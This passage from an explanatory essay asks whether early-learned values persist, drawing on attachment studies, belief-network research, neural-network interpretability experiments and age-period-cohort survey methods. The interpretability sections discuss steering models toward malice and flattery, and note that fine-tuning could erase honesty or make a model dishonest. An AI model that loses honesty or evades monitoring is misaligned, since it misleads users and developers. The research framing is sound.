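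This gives the depth explanation a mechanism that works before any change takes place, because the early expectation affects the evidence that might have corrected it. But it also involves volume, because the suspicious man meets more coldness than other people, so his exposure to confirming evidence keeps growing. One way to separate the two explanations would be to give him a friend who stays warm however he behaves. If his suspicion then faded as fast as a recently learned one, the early expectation would have lasted only because it controlled his exposure.

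*A Critical Exploration of Child-Parent Attachment as a Contextual Construct* explains that, in Bowlby's account, people fit new experiences into their existing working models but also revise those models to accommodate new relationships. Attachment researchers disagree about how much of the original model survives decades of revision.

### Measuring attachment at one and at twenty

The standard test of infant attachment is the Strange Situation, which Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth developed with her students. In a laboratory, researchers separate a 12-month-old from a parent and then reunite them. About 60 percent of infants are upset when the parent leaves, but go to the parent on return and calm down easily (secure). Up to 20 percent are extremely distressed and hard to soothe afterwards (anxious-resistant), and about 20 percent show little distress and avoid the parent on return (avoidant).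 Measures of heart rate and stress hormones suggest that the separation distresses avoidant infants too.

Researchers cannot use the same test on adults, so they use interviews or questionnaires. In the Adult Attachment Interview, adults describe their childhood relationships with their parents and support the description with memories. Coders judge how coherent the account is, and pay less attention to whether the childhood was happy. A woman who calls her mother wonderful but cannot recall a single example would not score as secure, while one who gives a clear and balanced account of a harsh mother could. Questionnaires about close relationships measure anxiety, such as the fear that a partner will leave, and avoidance, which is discomfort with depending on others.

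A low correlation between attachment measured in infancy and in adulthood can mean that people changed, or that a baby's behaviour at a reunion and an adult's way of talking about childhood reflect partly different things.

### Two models, two curves

*Attachment Stability From Infancy to Adulthood* (Fraley, 2002) expresses the disagreement about revision as two mathematical models. In the revisionist model, new experiences gradually overwrite early expectations. In the prototype model, people also revise their expectations, but an early version, the prototype, survives unchanged and keeps influencing the revised ones.

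The models differ in how well security in infancy should predict security later. Researchers express this as a correlation, which is 1 if children keep their exact positions relative to one another and 0 if the early ranking gives no information about the later one. The version that Fraley and Roberts published has two equations. The numbers below are the ones they obtained for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, but the structure is the same for attachment:

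security next year = 0.35 × security + 0.35 × surroundings + 0.33 × prototype + chance

surroundings next year = 0.35 × security + 0.35 × surroundings + chance

All quantities are scaled to have a variance of 1. At age 1, security has a correlation of 1 with itself, 0.245 with surroundings and 0.33 with the prototype. Its correlation with security at age 2 is therefore 0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.245 + 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.54. Repeating this step gives the correlations with security at later ages, and deleting the prototype term gives the revisionist curve.

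| Age at second test | Correlation with age 1, prototype model | Correlation with age 1, revisionist model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 21 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

When two ages are far enough apart, only the prototype links security at one to security at the other. The correlation between them then equals the product of the prototype's correlations with security at each age. The prototype's correlation with security is 0.33 at age 1 and rises to about 0.71 in adulthood, because the prototype shapes people's surroundings, which in turn affect them. So the correlation between security in infancy and in adulthood levels off at 0.24, and the correlation between security at two distant ages in adulthood levels off at about 0.51.

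Adults are therefore more stable than infants in this model, even though its equations don't change with age and a year's experience has the same effect at 40 as at 2. This matters for the timing explanation because many people take growing stability as a sign of falling plasticity.

A single correlation can't show which model is right. If the correlation in the revisionist model shrank by only 13 percent a year, it would be 0.25 after ten years, the same as in the prototype model. The models would differ at 20 years, when the revisionist correlation would be 0.06. Fraley and Roberts therefore recommend at least three measurements, and preferably many more.

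Their own data were 3,218 correlations from 124 samples, covering five personality traits. For neuroticism, correlations with early childhood fell quickly and then levelled off at about 0.20 to 0.30. The full model's predictions typically differed from the observed correlations by 0.186. This error rose to 0.250 without the prototype and to 0.212 without the links between people and their surroundings.

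Those links are the part of the model closest to the depth explanation, because they let early expectations shape the life that later supports those expectations. They help the model fit the data, but less than the prototype does. The prototype explains very little by itself. It stays constant because nothing in the equations can change it. A good fit is evidence that something about people or their lives lasts, but it doesn't show whether it lasts because other things depend on it.

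### How stable attachment is

Fraley's meta-analysis of the first 19 years of life found that attachment was moderately stable and that the prototype model fit best. A larger meta-analysis later pooled 127 papers. *Early childhood attachment stability and change* (2020) included only studies that used methods derived from the Strange Situation, and found moderate stability between infancy and the early school years.

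Figures for individual groups of children can make attachment look more stable than it is. In the Australian cohort of *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity*, 80 percent of secure infants were still secure at preschool age, but 56 percent of insecure infants had also become secure. Across all 161 children, this amounts to a correlation of about 0.25 between infant and preschool security.

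Jones, Fraley and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of Attachment Style in Adolescence*, gave questionnaires to teenagers and their parents every year for five years, starting when the teenagers were about 14. *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences...* (Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues, 2025), the longest recent follow-up, traced 705 Americans from infancy to an average age of 28.6. Its early measures describe the quality of children's relationships, using sources such as videotaped play with the mother. The study therefore tests how far early experience predicts adult attachment and does not repeat one measure of attachment over time.

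| Source | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraley | Pooled studies | Attachment at different ages up to 19 | Correlations of about 0.25 to 0.39 |
| 127 pooled papers | 21,072 attachments | Intervals from two weeks to 29 years | 0.39 overall, no significant stability over more than 15 years |
| *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity* | 161 children | Infancy and preschool age | About 0.25 |
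| Jones and colleagues, teenagers | 176 at the start | First year and each of the next four | 0.31 to 0.60 |
| Jones and colleagues, parents | Parents of the teenagers | First year and each of the next four | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Dugan and colleagues | 705 adults | Early relationship with mother and attachment at about 29 | About 3 percent of variation, equal to a correlation of 0.17 |

The evidence is weakest at long intervals, which matter most for choosing between the models. The absence of significant stability beyond 15 years matches the revisionist model's prediction. But a study needs about 270 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, and few have followed that many infants into adulthood. Imperfect tests also make correlations look smaller. Fraley and Roberts put the reliability of personality tests at 0.72, which would make a true correlation of 0.24 appear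 as 0.17. The University of Illinois overview mentions an unpublished study that found a correlation of 0.17 between security in the Strange Situation and security in romantic relationships 20 years later.

Dugan and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect an effect of this size. In 2014, Groh and colleagues had reported that infant security in the same cohort was only weakly related to the interview at 18. Even so, early relationships with mothers predicted how people at 29 felt about their fathers, partners and best friends as well as their mothers. Early attachment would be expected to have such broad effects if it were a foundation for later relationships. The effects were small, though, and childhood friendships predicted some outcomes better, accounting for 10 to 11 percent of the variation in avoidance towards friends and partners.

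Several shorter studies, including the one of teenagers, also favour the prototype model. They show that people's security varies around a stable level. *An empirical test of prototype and revisionist models of attachment stability* found this in 157 Belgian children followed for six years from about age 11. *Patterns of Stability in Adult Attachment* (Vicary, Fraley and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern in 203 adults who answered questions daily for a month and 388 who answered weekly for a year. These results can't show that the stable level dates from infancy, because a stable factor that first appeared at 13 would fit the teenagers' data equally well.

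The questionnaires also explain part of the difference between teenagers and parents. The teenagers' questionnaire was shorter and less reliable, with a reliability of about 0.7, against about 0.9 for the parents' questionnaire. Correcting for this raises the average correlation from 0.42 to roughly 0.6 for teenagers and from 0.72 to roughly 0.8 for parents.

If working models are foundations, other parts of a child's development should also depend on them. Nivison, Caldo and colleagues (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure*, cite meta-analyses in which early attachment correlated at 0.19 with children's social competence, −0.15 with aggressive or disruptive behaviour and −0.07 with symptoms such as anxiety. They add that publication bias may have affected these figures. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 4 percent of the differences in children's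 social competence, so most of those differences apparently do not depend on whatever the Strange Situation measures.

### Does the child stay the same, or the mother?

A child who is securely attached at 1 and at 15 has usually had the same mother throughout. If the mother has been responsive all along, the child may be secure at 15 because of how she behaves now. Continued exposure would then explain the stability without a prototype surviving from infancy.

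The curves can't show whether a correlation levels off at 0.24 because of a lasting expectation or an unchanging family. Fraley and Roberts point out that the model makes the same predictions whether the constant factor belongs to the person or to their environment.

Events that disrupt families offer a better test. *Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood* followed 50 infants for 20 years. Among the 18 whose mothers reported serious events such as life-threatening illness or abuse, 44 percent changed attachment class, compared with 22 percent of the other 32. This fits the view that consistent care keeps attachment stable. But only 15 people in total changed class, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

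Other findings on family disruption are inconsistent. Jones and colleagues found that conflict at home was associated with a weaker prototype for avoidance, and parental separation with a weaker prototype for anxiety. Among the Belgian children, conflict and divorce were associated with a stronger prototype. Jones and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and neither sample was large.

Changes in care also matter without a dramatic event. Dugan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of their cohort at age 18, in which people whose mothers had become more sensitive during childhood were less avoidant, and those whose mothers had become more depressed were more anxious. Most of the cohort still lived at home then, so these results could reflect recent care as well as early care.

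By 29, most participants had jobs and many had partners. Their early relationships with their mothers still partly predicted their attachment to people who had played no part in those relationships, so continuing daily care from the mother cannot be the whole reason. Shared genes could also contribute. The University of Illinois page on Fraley's research reports little evidence that genes influence attachment in childhood, but some evidence that they do in adulthood. A mother and daughter might therefore be similarly anxious at 30 even if the daughter did not learn it as a baby.

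A finding on the same page seems to support timing, but it may also reflect amount of exposure. Parental divorce is more strongly associated with insecurity towards parents in adulthood if it happened in early childhood. However, a child whose parents separate when she is 3 also spends more of her childhood away from one of them than a child whose parents separate when she is 15.

To separate the effects of an early expectation from those of continued care, researchers would need children whose care changes for reasons unrelated to the children or their families. The Bucharest lottery provided this for children in institutions, but only for moves from neglect to a family. Children who have responsive care at first and then lose it would be more informative, but nobody could ethically arrange that. The girl who spends two years with an honest grandmother is a similar case. If she stays secure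 for decades among unreliable people, continued exposure is not the reason.

### Do central attitudes change less?

Political attitudes are closer to values than working models are, and research on them tests Rokeach's predictions more directly. *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics* (Brandt and Sleegers, 2021) treats a person's political beliefs as a network in which attitudes influence one another and outside events can influence any of them.

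The connections in such a network make a central attitude harder to change by direct argument, but they also expose it to changes elsewhere in the network. Suppose an attitude has six neighbours that each support it with a strength of 1, and an argument pushes against it with a strength of 4. The attitude survives, whereas one with three neighbours would not. But if two of the six neighbours reverse and push against the attitude, net support falls to 4 − 2 = 2, and the same argument succeeds.

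In Wimsatt's picture, later steps depend on earlier ones but not the reverse, so changing a late step leaves the early ones intact. In a network of beliefs, dependence can go both ways. Marta's honesty may support her friendships, but it is also supported by her friends, so a new set of friends might weaken it.

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, tested whether changing one attitude affects others. They ran two survey experiments, each with about 3,000 Americans. They estimated how attitudes were connected from the first round of answers, and before the second round they registered predictions about which attitudes would change and by how much. They conclude that the network can predict where such changes will occur. This supports Rokeach's prediction about spreading effects, since related attitudes change together.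 Testing his prediction about resistance would require a different experiment that puts equal pressure on central and peripheral attitudes.

To run this test, researchers have to know which attitudes are central. Brandt, Sibley and Osborne (2019), in *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?*, analysed seven waves of a representative survey in New Zealand and found that attachments to political groups and labels were more central than positions on issues. If people also keep their party loyalties longer than their views on tax, centrality might be the reason. But the apparent centrality might also be a measurement artifact. When people answer a question consistently from year to year, their answers contain less random error. This raises the question's correlations with other questions and makes the attitude look more central.

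Networks of this kind also describe a population. People who support abortion rights often oppose the death penalty, but a given person may see no connection between the two. In Grossmann's interview *How we connect our political beliefs*, the political psychologist Mark Brandt argues that the links people see for themselves better predict how their opinions will change. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (2024) similarly argues that most research cannot answer the field's main questions because it doesn't measure the connections inside individuals. The paper uses a task in which people judge how similar their attitudes are to one another. However, similarity doesn't show that one attitude depends on another. A man may think that honesty and punctuality are alike, yet still value one if he stopped valuing the other.

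Other people complicate the measurement further. *Networks of beliefs* (2025) connects a person's beliefs to those of the people around him. When his friends share an attitude, they reinforce the support it gets from his other beliefs and keep exposing him to it. If he keeps a central attitude for decades, its depth and the amount of exposure may both be responsible.

None of these studies compares attitudes learned early with equally central ones learned late. Making that comparison would require measuring how much else depends on each attitude. The obvious way is to remove an attitude and see what else fails. Nobody can do this to a person, but researchers can attempt it in a neural network.

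## Foundations: measuring what later learning depends on in neural networks

Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so if a network's later skills get worse when researchers remove an early representation, that alone is weak evidence that those skills depend on it.

### A score for dependence

A simple measure of dependence subtracts the harm that any removal of the same size would do:

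dependence = loss in later skills after removing the early representation − loss after a matched random removal

The randomly chosen parts are a good match for the early representation if they are equal in number to its parts, are in the same layers and are active about as often.

Suppose two networks learned to represent honesty early and later learned to judge whether someone has broken a contract. Researchers remove the honesty representation from one copy of each network and a matched random set of parts from another copy. They then retrain all the copies on contract cases, keeping the removed parts switched off so the networks can't relearn them.

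| Contract cases judged correctly | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 80% | 80% |
| Honesty representation removed | 50% | 50% |
| Random parts removed | 70% | 70% |
| **Dependence** | **20 points** | **20 points** |
| Honesty representation removed, then retrained | 78% | 62% |
| Random parts removed, then retrained | 79% | 79% |
| **Dependence after retraining** | **1 point** | **17 points** |

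Without the random removal, both networks would seem to have a dependence of 30 points. The retraining is needed to tell them apart, because network A soon learns another way to judge contracts and network B does not. This matters for durability because the training that weakens a value also lets the rest of the network adapt. In network A, the contract skill would do little to protect honesty.

Even in network B, a foundation such as honesty is protected only while training keeps using what is built on it. A training algorithm responds only to errors on the data it is using at the time. If a customer fine-tunes the model on cooking recipes, damage to its contract skill causes no errors on the recipes, so the algorithm can overwrite honesty.

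Real scores can be much higher than 20. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, removed single parts from the circuits behind seven capabilities in Pythia, a family of small open models with published checkpoints. Removing one of these parts typically left 17 percent of the capability, while removing a random part left all of it, so the dependence was 83 points. But each part belonged to the capability's own circuit, so it was not necessarily a foundation left over from earlier learning.

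Whether later learning depends on a representation is easy to confuse with how early the network learned it and how easily researchers can read it out. A representation can be learned early and be easy to read out without anything else depending on it. Similarly, the boy who always finishes his plate learned that value early, and it is easy to see in his behavior, but nothing else he learned depends on it.

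### Why broad distinctions come first

Networks tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, which makes the broad ones look like foundations. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived this order for deep linear networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. In one example, the network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, and each of the four has a property of its own, such as flying or having petals.

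The relation between items and properties breaks down mathematically into separate distinctions, such as animal or plant, and bird or fish. Each has a strength s, which is larger if the distinction explains more of the data. If the network starts with very small weights, its knowledge of a distinction at time t is:

a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the tiny amount it starts with, and τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. The curve stays near zero, climbs steeply and levels off at s. The time it takes to rise from ε to within ε of s is about:

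t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

If a broad distinction has a strength of 4, a fine one has a strength of 1, and ε is 0.01, the network learns the broad distinction in 1.5τ and the fine one in 4.6τ. In a network with only one layer of weights, the learning time is not divided by s. The times are then 6.0τ and 4.6τ, so the network learns the fine distinction first.

This linear network learns the broad distinction first because that distinction explains more of the data. The equation for each distinction contains only that distinction's own strength, so the network would learn to tell birds from fish on the same schedule even if it never learned to tell animals from plants. Real language models are not linear, and their later learning may well build on what came before, but the order of learning can't show that it does.

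### Tracing the influence of data by stage

The same kind of network shows that an example can help at one stage of training and do harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured how much one example affects another at each point in training. They sampled many slightly different versions of the network around a checkpoint and checked whether versions with a lower error on example i also had a lower error on example j:

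influence of i on j = −Cov(error on i, error on j)

A negative value means that more weight on example i would reduce the error on j. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hindered this once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by retraining without particular examples. Leaving an example out only during the stage when its measured influence peaked did more damage than leaving it out at other times.

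They found similar reversals in Pythia models. Very early in training, learning about opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa. As the model learned to tell them apart, learning about one hindered learning about the other. In a small language model, they also gave extra weight to text with repeated patterns, which teaches a model to continue a pattern it has already seen. The extra weight sped up learning much more when they applied it as this ability was starting to form than when they applied it earlier.

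Many older methods add up an example's influence over the whole of training, which can hide effects that change during training. If an example lowers an error by 5 points early on and raises it by 5 later, its total influence is zero, even though it changed the error both times.

Training data can influence a model without later learning depending on it, because later training can erase an early effect. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each example by how far it moves a model towards its final weights, and finds that literature has more influence early in pretraining and scientific and technical text has more later. These scores show which text shaped the model at each stage, but not whether its scientific knowledge would suffer if it lost what it learned from literature. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer to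 measuring dependence by tracing particular circuits to the data that formed them, then changing the data to test the connection.

### Blocking a structure during training

Removing a part after training can exaggerate how much a network needs it, because a part that has lost its function may still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, compare such parts to the human tailbone. They therefore prevented a structure from forming rather than removing it later.

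Researchers trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Its attention heads are components that draw information from other words in the text. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, some heads abruptly specialise in grammatical relations. To fill the gap in "builds ugly ___", for example, one head may draw information from the verb and another from the adjective. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at picking the grammatical sentence out of a pair.

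The researchers controlled this structure by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. They tested the models after 100,000 steps.

| Treatment of the structure | Prediction error | Grammar test (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
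| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With the structure suppressed throughout training, the model beat chance by 17 points instead of its usual 24, so its grammar depends partly on the structure. Because the suppression was still active at the end of training, the low score could mean that the model needs the structure to learn grammar, or only that it needs the structure to use what it has learned.

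The models with temporary suppression provide more evidence about early learning. Blocking the structure for 3,000 steps did no harm and slightly improved prediction, though this advantage faded with longer training. When the researchers kept blocking it well past step 6,000, the model settled into another strategy, and the usual jump in grammatical attention did not occur even after they lifted the penalty. The structure could therefore be delayed, but only until a competing strategy took over. Kleinman and colleagues' two pathways competed in much the same way.

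### Freezing and transplanting

Researchers can also freeze a network's early layers partway through training and let the rest continue learning. If the network still picks up later skills, its early layers were already good enough to support them. This doesn't show that the network needed those particular early layers, since different ones might have worked as well.

Transplants avoid part of this problem by comparing layers with different histories. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. A model switched from German to French soon lost its German. After 4,000 steps of French, it predicted German word fragments with 25.9 percent accuracy, barely better than the 25.4 percent it reached with shuffled input. But it later relearned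 German in 14 percent fewer steps than a model previously trained only on French, and 13 percent fewer than one that had started with English.

The researchers then swapped blocks of layers between the German-first model and the French-only one. Swapping the first four of the twelve layers, which process raw features of sound below the level of recognisable speech sounds, reduced the relearning advantage most. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that early learning lasts when later learning comes to depend on it. They never lowered the learning rate, so a falling rate can't explain why the traces survived. Amount of exposure doesn't explain them well either, since in most language pairs the traces peaked after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 training steps in the first language and slowly shrank with more.

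Another explanation is that French can use many of the same sound features as German. French training would then have changed those layers little, whether or not anything depended on their specifically German features. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to remove the German trace and check whether this harms the model's French more than a matched random removal does. Either way, the model kept the trace but could no longer recognise German.

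The result of a transplant can also depend on its direction. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a task on which language models temporarily do worse than chance, then recover as one attention head matures. Putting the mature head into earlier checkpoints partly repaired their performance, while matched control transplants did not. But replacing that head in the mature model didn't bring back the below-chance performance, so other parts must also have improved. The head depended on an early layer almost entirely through indirect routes, so measuring only the direct connection would have missed nearly all of that dependence.

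### Following features through training

To find out which early representations survive, researchers need to recognise the same representation at different checkpoints. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that each respond to something fairly specific, such as legal boilerplate. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features across checkpoints when they were active on the same words.

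About 50 features in each model kept a stable pattern of activity through most of training. Most of these were already present after the first 1 percent of training. The researchers removed all the stable features at once and compared the rise in prediction error with the rise after two other removals. A rise of 0.90 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5.

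| Features removed | Rise in error, smaller model | Rise in error, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Equally broad features without a stable history | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features, matched by layer and activity | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the smaller model, the score for dependence on the long-lived features nearly triples, from 0.33 to 0.91, when the control is narrow features instead of broad ones. In the larger model, removing the narrow features does more damage than removing the broad controls, the reverse of the smaller model. Removing the long-lived features does the most damage in every comparison, though in the smaller model the margins of error for the two broad groups overlap. Removing features one at a time showed no such difference, but single removals can understate dependence because a network can often compensate for one missing part.

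Stecher and colleagues also found that the smaller model relied much more on some of its 51 long-lived features than on others. They sorted the features by how confidently another language model could label them. Removing the 32 labeled most confidently, which responded to things like sentence openings and word endings, raised the error by only 0.001. Removing the other 19, which mostly responded to stray characters and fragments of text, raised it by 0.91.

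An early feature may also take on its mature role only later. In one experiment, researchers kept each long-lived feature's pattern of activity but replaced its effect on the model with the effect it had after 1,000 training steps. This did as much damage as deleting the features. Part of that damage may come from the method, however, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching features across checkpoints is error-prone because separately trained autoencoders learn partly different features.

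Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning one set of features for several checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used them to measure how much each feature helps a model make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated the effect of removing a feature at each checkpoint, then calculated how the total divides between checkpoints:

share at checkpoint 2 = |effect at 2| / (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2|)

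They also extended this to three checkpoints. In a Pythia model, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had 53 percent of its effect at 1 billion tokens of training, 33 percent at 4 billion and 15 percent at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99 percent of its effect at the last checkpoint. So early features can lose most of their importance, and others can become important only late in training. The shares don't measure absolute size, so a feature that barely matters at any checkpoint can still have a large share at one. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study forgetting, cautions against treating crosscoder features as ground truth.

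### Character traits in pretraining

The work closest to values concerns traits such as malice and flattery. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits at 17 pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. For malice, they had the model continue stories about a cruel character and a harmless one, then subtracted its average internal activity during the harmless stories from its average during the cruel ones. Adding the resulting direction, called a persona vector, to the model's activity should make the model act more maliciously.

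The first usable directions appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Some of these early directions still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant after post-training. However, their similarity to the final directions started at about 0.3, where 1 means identical and random directions score close to 0. Traits developed differently, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In Apertus, another open model, malice directions from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

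These directions appear early and are easy to read out, but the experiments don't show that anything depends on them. Adding a direction shows only that the model responds to it. To measure dependence, researchers would have to remove the direction and compare the damage to later skills with the damage from removing a random one.

A lasting representation of a trait is also different from a lasting value. A model needs some concept of malice to predict what a villain will say, whether or not it tends to behave like one. In Olmo 3, the stage of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers made the model harder to steer towards malice and flattery, but steering along the directions for both still worked. A model could likewise keep an early representation of honesty through every stage of training and still stop being honest.

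A trait can even be easier to remove when a model represents it clearly. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. With more 4chan text, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the models' internal activity. The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, in some cases by steering them away from the toxic direction.

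| Method of reducing toxicity | Toxicity score, clean pretraining | Toxicity score, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

More exposure made toxicity stronger at first but less durable afterwards, the opposite of what the volume explanation predicts. Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the other model's, but weak steering reduced it little in either model.

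Li and colleagues attribute the result to entanglement, which they define as a feature's greatest overlap with any other:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

Each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. In a tiny network with more features than dimensions, a feature became less entangled as the researchers added data about it. If the same happens in language models, training can suppress a well-separated trait without disturbing much else. That fits the depth explanation, although overlapping features may just share space without either depending on the other. The study also varied the amount of toxic text in training but not its timing, so it doesn't test whether starting early matters.

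It is good that toxicity can be removed easily. If honesty works the same way, a model with a clean, separate representation of it would be easier for its developers to monitor, but a customer could also make the model dishonest more easily.

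## Separating age, period and cohort in surveys of values

If older people value tradition more than younger people do, they may have learned to value it as children and never stopped, or they may have come to value it as they aged. Some surveys have asked Americans the same questions since the 1950s, but even decades of repeated surveys do not settle which explanation is right.

### Three slopes and one equation too few

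Survey researchers divide the influences on people's answers into three kinds. Age effects come from growing older, period effects come from current events and reach everyone at once, and cohort effects are differences between people born in different years. A value that people learn early and keep should appear as a cohort effect. In the simplest model, each influence has a constant slope:

score = constant + α × age + π × survey year + γ × birth year

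Birth year equals survey year minus age, so these are really only two variables. If we add any number k to α and γ and subtract it from π, the predicted score changes by:

k × age − k × survey year + k × birth year = 0

Suppose a survey scores people from 0 to 100 on how much they value tradition. In 2000, 40-year-olds average 50 and 60-year-olds average 60. In 2020, the averages for those ages are 44 and 54. At least three explanations fit all four numbers exactly.

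| Account | Age slope α | Period slope π | Cohort slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing raises the score, and the times lower it for everyone | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Ageing raises the score, and people born later score lower | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Ageing has no effect, the times raise the score, and people born later score much lower | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Setting k to 0.3 turns the middle row into the top one, where birth year makes no difference. Setting it to −0.2 turns the middle row into the bottom one, where birth year accounts for the whole gap between 40- and 60-year-olds. Interviewing a million more people would make the four averages more precise but would not show which row is correct. Second-language researchers have the same problem, because a learner's years of exposure equal her current age minus the age at which she was first exposed.

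Many researchers have tried to get around this by adding a small assumption, for example that two neighbouring age groups have the same age effect. In the tradition example, assuming that the age effect is the same at 40 and 41 forces α to be 0 and selects the bottom row. Fosse and Winship (2019) argue in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* that newer statistical methods also rely on such assumptions but make them harder to see. One popular method picks the solution closest to zero, but the true slopes may be far from it.

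### What the data do settle

Some sums of the slopes stay the same whatever k is. The sum α + π is the yearly change in a cohort's score as the cohort ages, which is 0.2 in the example. The sum π + γ is the yearly change in the score at a fixed age, which is −0.3. Fosse and Winship call these sums θ₁ and θ₂.

Researchers can also identify bends in the curves. Suppose that in one solution the cohort effect rises by 5 points between people born in 1940 and those born in 1950, then falls by 1 point between 1950 and 1960. Adding 0.3 points a year to the cohort slope changes these to rises of 8 and 2 points. In both versions, the second change is 6 points lower than the first. A researcher can therefore tell that the trend changed for people born after 1950, but not whether it reversed or only slowed.

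To learn more, Fosse and Winship propose setting bounds, which means assuming a range for one slope and working out what it implies for the others:

π = θ₁ − α

γ = θ₂ − θ₁ + α

In the tradition example, suppose neither ageing nor the times lowered the score, so α and π are both at least 0. Then α must be between 0 and 0.2, and γ must be between −0.5 and −0.3. So even without knowing the exact effect of ageing, we can conclude that people born later value tradition less.

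Their analysis of American homicide arrests from 1980 to 2012 shows how much the estimated cohort slope depends on the assumptions. They first assumed that men's arrest rates rise with age until 20 to 24 and then fall. This left the cohort slope anywhere between −1.453 and 1.427, so later-born men could have been either more or less violent. They then also assumed that homicide had not fallen steadily between the early 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine spread. With both assumptions, the cohort slope was between −1.458 and −0.724, so later-born men were less violent.

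Criminologists have good evidence about how crime changes with age, but we know much less about whether ageing alone makes people more honest or more traditional, which is often the question in dispute. Bounds on a cohort slope for values are therefore likely to be wide, or to rest on assumptions that a critic would reject. Even a precisely known cohort slope would not show whether a value lasts because of when people learned it, how much they were exposed to it, or what they built on it.

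### Events that count more at eighteen

The impressionable-years hypothesis is that the same event changes people more at some ages than at others, which statisticians call an interaction between age and period. This is a stronger claim than that cohorts differ.

Suppose a scandal in 1974 lowers trust in politicians by 6 points among 18-year-olds and by 2 points among 50-year-olds. A period effect would have lowered trust equally in both groups. A cohort effect, in the standard model, would have made the two groups differ before the scandal as well. The interaction between age and period creates a new difference of 4 points in 1974. If that difference lasts, it will appear in later surveys as a cohort effect.

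In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Krosnick and Alwin compared two hypotheses using American election surveys in which the same people were interviewed repeatedly in 1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, people change their attitudes easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become resistant and stay that way. Under the increasing-persistence hypothesis, resistance grows gradually throughout life.

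Random errors in people's answers look like changes of attitude, so the two must be separated. Three interviews make this possible. Let q be the reliability of the answers, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the stability of the true attitude between neighbouring interviews. If reliability is constant, the correlations between the answers are:

r₁₂ = q × s₁₂

r₂₃ = q × s₂₃

r₁₃ = q × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Reliability is therefore q = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. If neighbouring answers correlate at 0.63 and the first and last at 0.567, reliability is 0.7 and the true attitude's stability is 0.9.

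Krosnick and Alwin's results supported the impressionable-years hypothesis but not the increasing-persistence hypothesis. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers than middle-aged people, but the researchers attributed this to random error rather than real change.

The Watergate study, *Opening "Openness to Change"*, also supports the impressionable-years hypothesis. Because it held exposure constant, its results are evidence against the idea that young adults change more only because more happens to them.

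However, both studies are about how easily people change, and the timing explanation also requires the change to last. Neither shows why the young respond more. One possible reason is that an 18-year-old had seen fewer presidents than a 50-year-old, so Watergate was a larger share of what she knew about politics.

### A running tally of presidents

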